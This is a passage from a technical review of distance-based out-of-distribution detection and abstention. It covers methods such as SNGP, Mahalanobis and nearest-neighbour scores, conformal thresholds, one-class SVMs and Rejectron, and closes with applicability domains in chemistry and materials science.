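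This *minimax* argument assumes a worst case, for which Liu and colleagues state two conditions: outside the training region, the true class is always the one that hurts the model most, and all classes differ in meaning. A cancer model can come close to meeting these conditions if mistaking one type of cancer for another leads to the wrong treatment. But if a classifier trained on the class "truck" sees a pickup truck, "truck" is a sensible answer, and uniform probabilities would discard it. The argument also covers only which probabilities to state, and includes neither an option to abstain nor a penalty for abstaining.

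### SNGP: preserving distances through the network

For a deep network to respond to distance, its features must preserve distances between inputs, and its output layer must respond to distances between features. Liu and colleagues express the requirement on the features h(x) as

L₁·d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·d(x, x′),

with both constants above 0. The upper bound is an ordinary Lipschitz bound. The lower bound rules out feature collapse because it keeps distinct inputs apart.

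Their *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process* (SNGP), which they first published in 2020, uses residual networks to achieve this. Each block in such a network adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g has a Lipschitz constant α below 1, the corrections to two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, so the block multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. After m such blocks, the factor lies between (1 − α)ᵐ and (1 + α)ᵐ.

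*Spectral normalization* keeps α small. At each training step, it estimates how much a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector and scales the matrix down if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit.

| Lipschitz constant α of each correction | Smallest factor after 10 blocks | Largest factor after 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |

With α = 0.5, the guarantee is weak, since two inputs may become a thousand times closer together than they started. But a very small α pushes each block towards copying its input, which limits what the network can learn. The guarantee also requires as many features as input variables, and most networks have far fewer. Liu and colleagues therefore aim only to preserve distances approximately, and choose the limit using validation data.

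SNGP's output layer is a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel on the network's features, approximated with random Fourier features and the Laplace method. Far from the training features, the class scores therefore return to their prior and the class probabilities become uniform, which is the best prediction there under the minimax argument.

Some training examples reduce the variance more than others. With two classes, SNGP weights each example by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. The weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so an example that the network classifies with 99% confidence counts about 1/25 as much as a borderline one.

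A two-dimensional test with two crescent-shaped classes shows why SNGP needs both spectral normalization and a Gaussian process. With spectral normalization alone, the features kept unfamiliar points apart from the training data, but the ordinary output layer was still confident far from that data. With the Gaussian process alone, the features collapsed, and the model was confident about a separate cluster of unfamiliar points. Only the combination gave low confidence away from the data. On larger image and language tasks, Liu and colleagues report that SNGP did better than other single-network methods, and that combining several SNGP models helped further.

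One of two gaps in the argument for SNGP is the definition of distance awareness, which Liu and colleagues base on the average distance to the training data. If half the examples lie at 0 and half at 10, every point from 0 to 10 has an average distance of 5, so the definition treats the empty middle as no farther from the data than the examples themselves. The variance of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel is higher in the middle than at the examples, which makes it more useful for abstaining.

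The other gap is that the theory allows any meaningful distance d, while spectral normalization, as Postels and colleagues point out, works with the ordinary Euclidean distance between inputs. For images, this is the pixel distance that placed the stripes closer to a grey square than to their shifted copy. Euclidean distance also treats all input variables alike, so a network that preserved it well would register x₂ = 1,000 whether x₂ was a blood test or a planet's temperature.

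### Distances for networks that are already trained

DUQ and SNGP change how a network is trained, while other methods take an already trained network and only measure where a new input's features lie relative to those of the training set.

Lee and colleagues introduced one such method in 2018, based on the *Mahalanobis distance*. It computes the mean μ_c of the features of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features spread around their class means. *ReMaD* (2026) describes the resulting OOD score for a feature vector z as the squared distance to the nearest class centre,

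min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ measures each direction relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Moving one unit away from a class mean along the first feature then adds 1 to the score, while moving one unit along the second adds 100.

Points with equal scores for a class lie on an ellipsoid around the class mean, and the ellipsoids have the same shape for every class. If the real clusters have other shapes, the score can be misleading. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations found that such scores were sometimes brittle or failed to separate out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution ones.

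*Deep nearest neighbours*, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters. It rescales all feature vectors to length 1 and scores an input by its cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, to the k-th nearest training example. Searching the stored features for every new input takes a lot of computation when the dataset is large. *MahaVar* (2026) reduces this by using a random 1% of the training set when it tests the method, with k = 3 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

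The rescaling weakens the score for very remote inputs. As an input moves outward along a ray, the features of a ReLU network eventually move in a straight line. Their direction therefore approaches a limit, and the cosine distance to any training example levels off, possibly at a small value. The Mahalanobis distance of the unscaled features keeps growing as long as the features keep changing.

Mukhoti and colleagues proposed *deep deterministic uncertainty* (DDU) in 2021. The method trains a network with spectral normalization, then fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. It treats an input as unfamiliar if the combined density at its features is low. DDU does not use the network's confidence in its prediction to compute this density.

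### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A system that abstains to avoid mistakes needs an uncertainty score that is higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. Postels and colleagues tested whether distance-based scores have this property as images gradually become less like the training data. They call the property calibration, though that word more often means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

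They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. They also trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene. One version of this task used corrupted photographs. The other used scenes from a driving simulator, with training scenes set at midday and test scenes in which the sun set or the rain grew heavier.

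The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones. *Softmax entropy* measures how evenly an ordinary network spreads its class probabilities. *Monte Carlo dropout* averages several predictions, each made with a different random set of units switched off.

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Street photographs, corrupted | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
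| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU did worse than softmax entropy on every task and slightly worse than random guessing in simulated driving. SNGP was the best of the distance-based methods that worked on all four tasks, but it never matched the ensemble. It beat softmax entropy on three tasks and nearly tied it on the fourth. DUQ scored 0.773 on CIFAR-10, just below softmax entropy.

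The same distance-based methods were competitive at detecting OOD inputs, so their poor results here do not show that they failed to detect the change in the images. At dusk, all parts of a street may have unusual features, even though the network still labels most of the road correctly. Postels and colleagues explain that features contain much information irrelevant to whether a prediction is correct, and they advise against relying purely on distances or densities in feature space if the uncertainty has to track errors. SNGP may have done better because it derives its uncertainty from the prediction itself.

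Stronger protection against feature collapse did not reliably help either. When Postels and colleagues tested networks on rotated digits, DUQ tended to separate right from wrong predictions less well with a stronger gradient penalty (a correlation of −0.83). Stronger protection tended to improve separation (a correlation of 0.76) in a method that instead trains the network to reconstruct the input from its features, so the features have to retain information that classification alone would discard.

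### RBF networks with several layers

DUQ has only one RBF layer, and the ordinary layers below it can still collapse the features. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Khanna, Ling and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a network from several RBF layers. Each layer compares its input with a set of learned centres and passes on a weighted sum of the similarities.

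Simply stacking radial basis function layers removes the low confidence that a single layer has far from its training data. An input far from all centres produces a vector of zeros, which should indicate that it is unfamiliar. But training found a shortcut in which the early layers had centres near every class except one. Inputs from the remaining class therefore also produced zeros, and a later layer used a centre at zero to assign them to that class. The trained networks classified the training data correctly, but they also assigned every remote input to the remaining class with high confidence.

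To prevent this, Khanna and colleagues added a *depression mechanism*, which carries a familiarity value from layer to layer. In each layer, the new value is

dep_new = (largest similarity to a centre) × min(1.05 × dep_old, 1).

The value dep_old starts at 1, and each layer multiplies its similarities by min(1.05 × dep_old, 1). Suppose the largest similarity in the first of four layers is 0.01. Even if the input matches a centre perfectly in all later layers, with a similarity of 1, its final class score is only about 0.012. The factor 1.05 lets the similarity recover slightly from one layer to the next, but not enough for a remote input to be treated as familiar.

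This did not work either, because the network learned at least one very wide kernel in each layer, which gave almost every input a similarity near 1. Khanna and colleagues responded by giving wider kernels lower peaks, as in normal distributions.

A network with four RBF layers classified more than 97.5% of MNIST test digits correctly and detected images of clothing and of Japanese characters with an AUROC of 0.95. Deeper networks were hard to train because repeated multiplication by numbers below 1 weakens the training signal. For larger tasks, Khanna and colleagues therefore placed RBF layers on top of fixed features from general-purpose image models.

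The next table shows the AUROC of several scores on DINOv2 features. Near-OOD images resemble the training data (for example, CIFAR-100 photographs for a CIFAR-10 classifier), while far-OOD images are clearly different from it. The *relative Mahalanobis distance* subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to each class.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
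|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.867 | 0.903 | 0.678 | 0.730 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.775 | 0.947 |
| Multi-layer RBF network | 0.960 | 0.976 | 0.788 | 0.926 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.838 | 0.963 |

The RBF network beat softmax confidence in every comparison, including those with features from CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. But the relative Mahalanobis distance, which needs no special layers, had a higher AUROC than the RBF network in 14 of 16 comparisons across both feature sets.

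The choice of features also made a large difference. The RBF network's AUROC for near-OOD images on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.960 to 0.889 when its features came from an older network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Khanna and colleagues suspect that general-purpose models suffer less from feature collapse because they are trained on more varied data and without class labels, but they found no study that tests this.

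### Which distance works best

Distance scores do not always beat scores computed from the network's outputs. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, compared nearest neighbours with softmax confidence and with the *energy score*, log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)). Unlike the softmax, the energy score depends on the overall size of the class scores f₁ to f_K. The AUROC values below are averages over six OOD datasets.

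| Network and training data | Softmax confidence | Energy score | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.913 | 0.942 | 0.950 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.767 | 0.835 | 0.834 |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.975 |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 0.748 | 0.839 | 0.883 |

The nearest-neighbour score was clearly the best with one network, but with the other it led only slightly on CIFAR-10 and tied with the energy score on CIFAR-100. *Catalyst* then improved the nearest-neighbour score by using information that the features omit. The last layers of these networks average each feature over all positions in the image, which hides how strongly it responded at any one place. Hassan and colleagues added up the peak responses of all the features, with a cap on extreme values, and multiplied the nearest-neighbour score by the total. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, this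 raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.910.

The Mahalanobis distance performs much less consistently. In Ray (2026), *Don't Collapse Your Features*, it had an average AUROC of 0.679 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 0.867 for softmax confidence and 0.897 for nearest neighbours. Ray then applied the same distance to rescaled features from an early and a late layer, and combined it with two other signals in a small trained network. The resulting detector reached 0.948.

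The new detector had two advantages in this comparison. Ray trained its final stage on house numbers and random noise, and two of the three OOD test sets contained other images of these kinds. The detector also used a classifier with 93.1% accuracy, while the plain Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores used one with 87.1%.

Ray also tested adding *CenterLoss*, which pulls the features of each training example towards its class mean. This slightly raised accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray suggests that clusters can become so tight that they distort the covariance that the Mahalanobis distance relies on. However, the difference comes from a single training run of each version, and five runs with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.009.

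Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, cite an experiment that found the opposite: tighter clusters helped OOD detection. They tested many scores on several networks and four image datasets, and found that the best type of score depended on both how the features were arranged and how different the OOD images were. This may explain why such findings conflict.

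With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes worked best on near-OOD images, which resemble the training data. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images grew less similar to that data. Scores that compare features with class centres or class boundaries did better when the training features clustered tightly. For example, the Mahalanobis distance worked on small datasets but was unstable on ImageNet until later researchers rescaled the features.

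Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used this dependence to choose scores without any OOD examples. They took eight measurements of how tightly and regularly a network's training features cluster, and trained a simple model to use these to shortlist the scores likely to do well. They fitted the model on one type of network and applied it to another. The best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best available result than the strongest single score did. But this improvement depends on the user picking the best score from the shortlist, which would itself require some OOD examples.

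## Turning a distance into a decision to refuse

A learner that measures how far an input is from its training data still needs a rule for when to refuse. The simplest rule is to refuse when the distance exceeds a threshold, whether the distance is computed from the raw inputs or from the features of a deep network. With few assumptions, an engineer can limit how often this rule refuses familiar inputs. Limiting how often it accepts novel inputs is much harder, because nobody has a representative sample of them.

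### Setting the threshold on held-out examples

To set the threshold, the engineer takes a *calibration set* of familiar examples that the model did not train on and measures how far each one is from the training data. Training examples would not work for this, because each one is at distance zero from itself.

*Conformal* methods compare a new distance with these. For a distance, the formula that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* becomes

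p = (1 + number of calibration distances at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1),

where n is the size of the calibration set. The learner refuses if p is at most α, the chosen limit on false refusals. With 1,000 calibration distances and a limit of 5%, this happens when at most 49 of them are as large as the new one. The threshold is therefore the 951st smallest calibration distance, and the learner refuses anything beyond it.

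If the new input is familiar, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 distances. The learner refuses the input only if its distance is among the 50 largest, which has a probability of 50/1,001, just under 5%. This holds even if the distance measures similarity poorly, as long as the new input and the calibration examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable.

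The 5% false refusal rate is an average over possible calibration sets, but an engineer usually has only one. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of this rate for a single set, which is Beta(50, 951) in this example. Nine out of ten calibration sets give a rate between about 3.9% and 6.2%. With only 100 calibration distances, about one set in 20 gives a rate above 9%.

Bates and colleagues also show how to raise the p-values so that the limit holds for the engineer's own calibration set with a chosen probability, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration examples, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The learner then refuses fewer inputs, including fewer novel ones.

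### How many refusals are false

The conformal rule guarantees nothing about novel inputs. If feature collapse gives them the same distances as familiar ones, the learner refuses only 5% of them.

Suppose the distance works well enough for the rule to catch 90% of novel inputs. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are novel, the rule catches 90 of them and misses 10.

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
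| Familiar inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Novel inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| All inputs | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 refusals, or 15%, are of novel inputs, even though the false refusal rate is 5%. The learner still answers ten novel inputs. Limiting the false refusal rate to 1% would reduce false refusals from 495 to 99, but the learner would then answer more novel inputs.

If people review the refused inputs, the engineer may prefer to limit the share of refusals that are false, meaning that the input was familiar. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* keeps the expected share at or below a chosen limit α for a batch of m inputs. It sorts their p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and refuses the inputs with the k smallest p-values. All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, which can invalidate some statistical procedures, but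 Bates and colleagues prove that this one still keeps the expected share within α.

The procedure can stay within its limit by refusing nothing. With 1,000 calibration examples, no p-value can be below 1/1,001, so for the batch of 10,000 inputs and a limit of 10%, the procedure must refuse either no inputs or at least 100. If all 100 novel inputs are farther away than every calibration example, it refuses them all. If only 90 are that far away, it might refuse nothing.

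Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) calculate in *Beyond Validity* how severe this restriction can be. They assume 1,000 calibration examples, a batch of 1,000 inputs, a limit of 10%, and a distance that separates novel inputs perfectly. The procedure then catches all the novel inputs if there are ten, but only 3.1% of them on average if there are five. About 2,000 calibration examples would be enough to catch all five.

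They also show that two scores with the same AUROC can differ by tens of percentage points in the share of novel inputs caught. This is because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, while the procedure depends only on how many novel inputs lie beyond nearly all the calibration examples.

### When the calibration set no longer fits

Novel inputs hidden in the calibration set make the rule too lenient. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 calibration examples are novel and have the 50 largest distances. The 951st smallest distance then belongs to one of them, so the learner accepts every input with a smaller distance. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that such contamination often pushes the false refusal rate well below its limit and lets more real outliers through.

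A change in the familiar inputs can also make the learner refuse too often. If a camera ages and all its pictures move away from the training data, the learner will refuse more than 5% of ordinary pictures. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a correction that weights each calibration example in proportion to how much more common inputs like it have become. The correction cannot help when no calibration example resembles the new conditions, because there are no relevant examples to reweight.

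Reweighting also weakens the guarantee for batches. Lim (2026) proves in *Almost Controlled* that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can exceed its limit when it uses weighted p-values, although earlier experiments had suggested otherwise. Lim's main example comes from a related task, selecting cases whose unknown outcome is above a threshold. With 80 calibration examples, eight new cases and a limit of 10%, the expected share of false selections was 11.4%. This took extreme weights, the largest 137 times the smallest. A different procedure, *weighted conformalized selection*, keeps to the limit exactly if the weights are known.

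### Learning the boundary directly

Other methods learn a boundary around the familiar inputs instead of choosing a threshold afterwards. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues proposed the *one-class support vector machine* in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (1999). They wanted a simple region that a new familiar input would fall outside with at most a chosen probability ν. The machine accepts an input x if

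a₁k(x, x₁) + … + aₙk(x, xₙ) ≥ ρ,

where k is a kernel and x₁ to xₙ are the training examples. The weights a₁ to aₙ are at least 0 and add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/(νn). Training chooses the weights that make the weighted examples as dissimilar from each other as possible, which favours examples at the edge of the data. It then sets ρ so that the boundary passes through some of them.

Every training example outside the boundary has the maximum weight, 1/(νn). Since the weights add up to 1, at most νn examples can be outside, and at least νn must have a weight above 0. Examples with a weight above 0 are called *support vectors*. With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, at most 50 are outside and at least 50 are support vectors.

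With an RBF kernel, the weighted sum falls to zero far from the data while ρ stays positive, so the machine refuses inputs there. In the two-point example, with training inputs at 0 and 1 and ℓ = 1, both weights are 0.5 and ρ is 0.80. The sum is 0.88 at x = 0.5 and 0.0002 at x = 5, and the machine accepts exactly the inputs from 0 to 1. With ℓ = 0.1, ρ is 0.5 and the sum at the midpoint is almost 0, so the machine refuses the midpoint too.

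The bound from ν applies to the training examples, which the machine used to draw its boundary, so new familiar inputs may fall outside more often. An engineer can correct this by treating the weighted sum as a score and calibrating it on held-out examples, since the conformal rule works with any score. The engineer should also choose ν with care, because the software library scikit-learn sets it to 0.5 by default, according to its page *sklearn.svm.OneClassSVM*, and this allows up to half the training examples to fall outside the boundary.

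A one-class machine treats all familiar inputs alike, but a classifier also has to assign each one a class. An ordinary two-class support vector machine with an RBF kernel computes a weighted sum of kernels plus a constant b. Far from the data the kernels approach zero and only b remains, so if b is positive, the machine assigns every remote input to the positive class.

*Open-set recognition* is classification where some inputs belong to none of the known classes. In *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014) require the probability of each class to fall as an input moves away from the known data, a property they call *compact abating probability*. A threshold on such a probability limits how much of the space far from the data is assigned to a class. The ordinary machine fails this requirement when b > 0.

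According to UCCS, the university where it was developed, the *Weibull-calibrated support vector machine* (W-SVM) uses three kinds of evidence: the probability that an input belongs to a class, the probability that it doesn't belong to the other classes, and a one-class model. It converts scores into probabilities with extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, because the examples nearest a boundary matter most. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) later built the *extreme value machine*, which surrounds selected training examples with a probability that falls with distance and can refuse inputs far from all of them.

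### Trading coverage for accuracy

The share of novel inputs caught is hard to measure in use, and the number of wrong answers often matters more. A *coverage–accuracy curve* shows how accuracy on the answered inputs changes as a stricter threshold lowers coverage, the share of inputs answered. Accuracy rises only if the learner is wrong more often on the refused inputs than on the rest. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) points out that refusing by distance assumes that inputs farther from the training data are more likely to be misclassified.

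In *Uncertainty Quantification for Rule-Based Models*, Kim (2022) plotted such curves for a Gaussian process under simulated drift. The task was to tell from the strength of two wireless signals whether a device was in one particular room. Kim trained a set of if-then rules on one part of the data, then recorded their errors on another part that only partly overlapped with it. Kim then trained a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel on 500 of these records to predict how likely the rules were to be wrong at each input. The test inputs came from the whole dataset, including regions absent from the Gaussian process's training data.

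Kim tested thresholds on the posterior mean and the posterior variance separately. The mean estimates the log odds of an error, so a mean of 0 corresponds to an error probability of 50%. In the first test, the system abstained when the mean was close to 0 and reversed the rules' answer when the mean was strongly positive. The results below are Kim's approximate figures, converted to counts for 1,000 inputs.

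| Coverage | Accuracy | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 50% | 80% | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| 40% | 90% | 360 | 40 | 600 |

Lowering coverage from 50% to 40% prevents 60 errors and loses 40 correct answers. By the logic of Chow's rule, this is worthwhile if a refusal is less than 60% as bad as an error.

The threshold on the mean rejects both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs in this experiment because the prior mean is 0 and the posterior mean returns to it far from the data. If Kim had chosen a prior mean that corresponded to a low error rate, the same threshold would have accepted unfamiliar inputs.

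In the second test, the system abstained only when the variance was high. Kim reports a similar trend, with confident predictions only where the data were dense, but gives no figures for it in the text. The length scale was also chosen by looking at the resulting maps, so these curves do not show how well an automatically fitted model would do.

A threshold on a finished model is not always the best way to abstain. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, describes a line of work that sets a fixed penalty for each abstention and trains a predictor and a separate rejector together. Its originators argued that thresholding a predictor's confidence is generally suboptimal unless the predictor is the best possible classifier. A threshold is easier to adjust, however. In Kim's tests, SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when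 to abstain, needed about 500 minutes of retraining for each new coverage target, while the Gaussian process needed a single ten-minute training run and then worked with any threshold.

### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

The conformal guarantee covers only familiar inputs, and a coverage–accuracy curve holds only for inputs like those in the test set. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser, 2020) shows that a guarantee on errors can hold even if an adversary chooses the test inputs, as long as the learner can abstain and receives the unlabelled test inputs in advance.

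A threshold fixed beforehand cannot provide this, because an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it. If the classifier misreads one ordinary-looking letter, the adversary can submit thousands of near copies. Each copy is about as close to the training data as the original, so a distance rule that accepts the original will accept the copies too, and the problem can be detected only by examining the batch as a whole.

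Their algorithm, *Rejectron*, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs.
3. Refuse every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining test inputs until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs.

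The proof assumes that the true labelling rule is one of the classifiers the learner considers. The true rule agrees with h on the training examples, so it is always a candidate in step 2. If h mislabelled more than a share ε of the test inputs without Rejectron refusing them, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Rejectron also never refuses a training example, so with enough training examples it will rarely refuse new inputs of the same kind.

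Rejectron therefore refuses because rules that fit the training examples disagree, and this disagreement need not increase with distance. In the two-point example, suppose the learner considers only rules that switch once from 0 to 1. Every such rule that fits the examples switches between them, so these rules all agree at x = 5 and Rejectron answers there. If the learner instead considers rules that give label 1 inside an interval and 0 outside, some of the intervals that fit include 5 and others do not. Rejectron then refuses inputs near 5 if the test set contains enough of them.

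With n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, Theorem 5.2 guarantees with probability 1 − δ that Rejectron refuses at most a share ε* of familiar inputs and answers at most a share 2ε* of test inputs wrongly, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

The guarantee also covers future inputs from the same test distribution. The number d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the learner's classifiers can label in every possible way, which is 2 for intervals. With 100,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.05, the learner refuses at most 4.5% of familiar inputs and answers at most 8.9% of test inputs wrongly. Halving both limits takes about four times as much data, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate for some classes.

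The theorem does not limit how many test inputs the learner refuses. If none of them resemble the training data, the learner may refuse them all. The theorem also assumes that each input's correct label stays the same between training and testing.

In an experiment with eight handwritten lower-case letters, an adversary filled half the test set with near copies of misread letters. SelectiveNet refused 24% of the test inputs and was wrong on 77% of those it answered. When capital letters replaced the near copies, its error rate was 0.8%. A simplified, one-round version of the method trained a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and refused inputs that the classifier clearly identified as test inputs. At a suitable threshold, it had few errors and few false refusals on both test sets.

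Having the test inputs in advance is realistic when a system works in batches, such as a daily review of uploaded images, but not when it must decide at once, like a car at a junction. Some online learners, which receive inputs one at a time, instead use a distance threshold that shrinks as they gain experience. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using their method in place of collecting representative data. If a face classifier has seen few dark-skinned people, refusing to classify them more often than others can itself do harm.

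Rejectron also needs a subroutine that finds the best-fitting classifier in the class, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that refusing only whole test sets would not avoid this difficulty, because any efficient method for doing so can be turned into an efficient method for refusing individual inputs, if neither makes assumptions about the training distribution. For classifiers with a flat boundary between two labels, both tasks are at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. They become tractable if, before seeing the test set, the learner may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

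The other option is to assume a well-behaved training distribution, such as a normal distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives faster algorithms for several classes under such assumptions, without assuming anything about the test distribution. The method repeatedly looks for a region where test inputs are much more common than training inputs, given the classifier's answers there, and refuses everything in it. Each step removes far more of the test distribution than of the training distribution, which keeps false refusals rare.

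## What refusal by distance has achieved in practice

Most systems that refuse by distance in practice have no proof like Rejectron's. Their users instead measure whether predictions inside the accepted region are more accurate than those outside it. Chemists have done this for more than twenty years, and ecologists and software researchers more recently. Errors tend to rise with distance in all three fields, but the gain from refusing ranges from very large to slight.

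### Applicability domains in chemistry

A chemist can measure a compound's toxicity in a laboratory or predict it from the compound's structure with a *quantitative structure–activity relationship* (QSAR) model. The *applicability domain* of such a model is the range of compounds for which its predictions are reliable.

In 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five kinds of information, including a defined applicability domain, that should accompany a QSAR model when a regulator considers it. OECD (2004) explains that these models are simplifications, so each gives reliable predictions only for certain chemical structures, physical properties and mechanisms of action. The document does not specify how to draw the boundary of that domain.

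European Union law allows a model's result to replace a laboratory test only if the substance falls within the model's applicability domain, according to the legal text in REACH Online's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*. OECD (2023) kept the domain in its checklist for models and added principles for assessing individual predictions, because a valid model can still give an invalid result for a particular substance.

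Early evidence that similarity predicts accuracy came from the drug company Merck. Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004), in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, used 20 of the company's own datasets to compare predictions with measurements for molecules left out of training. Predictions were most accurate for molecules with the highest similarity to their nearest training molecule, or with the most training molecules above a chosen level of similarity.

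*CAESAR models for developmental toxicity* (2010) reports a model that classified 49 of 58 test compounds correctly. Those 49 had an average similarity of 0.829 to their three most similar known compounds, compared with 0.717 for the nine it got wrong. But the two groups overlap, with standard deviations of 0.085 and 0.062 respectively. If both follow normal distributions, a threshold halfway between the averages would refuse about a quarter of the correct predictions and accept nearly a fifth of the wrong ones. The known compounds also included other test compounds, so the score does not measure only similarity to the training data.

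A more direct test is to withhold some kinds of molecules from training. *Ion mobility collision cross-section atlas for known and unknown metabolite annotation* (2020) describes a model that predicts a molecule's effective size as it drifts through a gas. Its developers removed one broad class of molecules at a time, such as lipids, and retrained the model on the rest. The typical error was 3.14% for the removed classes, about twice the 1.63% for the others. A chemist who can tolerate a typical error of 5% would still have no reason to refuse predictions for either group.

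### Kernel density as a measure of familiarity

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, a paper they revised in March 2025, replaced similarity to individual neighbours with a kernel density estimate. They applied it to models that predict properties of materials, such as the strength of steel. The dissimilarity of a material with features x is

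d(x) = 1 − density(x) / (highest density at any training example).

The score d is 0 where training examples are most concentrated. The kernel is zero beyond a fixed distance, so d is exactly 1 for any material farther than that from every training example. A learner using d can accept materials in several separate regions and refuse those in the empty space between them, which it could not do with a single boundary drawn around all the data.

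To choose a threshold, Schultz and colleagues first defined a good prediction as one whose error was below the average error of a naive model that always predicts the mean. They then chose the threshold that best balanced *precision* and *recall* on held-out materials, some of them very unlike the training data. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are good, and recall is the share of good predictions that the rule accepts.

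The table gives their results for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

| Data | Good predictions before refusing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 57% | 96% | 89% |
| Synthetic test function | 73% | 93% | 86% |
| Steel strength | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Superconductors | 62% | 62% | 100% |

On the diffusion data, refusing by density reduced the share of bad predictions from 43% to 4% and lost about a tenth of the good ones. On steel and superconductors, the chosen threshold excluded almost no predictions, so precision equals the share of good predictions before refusal. When this happens, Schultz and colleagues advise choosing a threshold that reaches a required precision.

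Even where the rule worked, its threshold rounded to 1.00, so it refused a material only if the density of training data nearby was below about 0.5% of its peak. The rule therefore treated moderately sparse regions as familiar.

The results look much better for groups of predictions. Schultz and colleagues grouped the held-out materials by similar values of d and checked whether each group's overall error was lower than the naive model's. With random forests, precision was 100% on all four datasets, and recall was 100% on three and 61% on superconductors. A single prediction can be accurate by luck in an unfamiliar region or poor in a familiar one, and grouping averages this out. Density is therefore more useful for finding regions where a model fails than for picking out individual failures. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may slightly favour the method because the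 groups depend on d.

The method is already part of a publicly available service. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) describes hosted models for 33 materials properties that label each new prediction as inside or outside the domain, once for the expected size of the error and once for the reliability of the stated uncertainty.

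### The area of applicability of a map

Ecologists map quantities such as soil properties by training a model on field samples and applying it to climate or satellite data for a whole region. The samples often leave large gaps. One global map of soil nematodes includes predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, where there were no samples.

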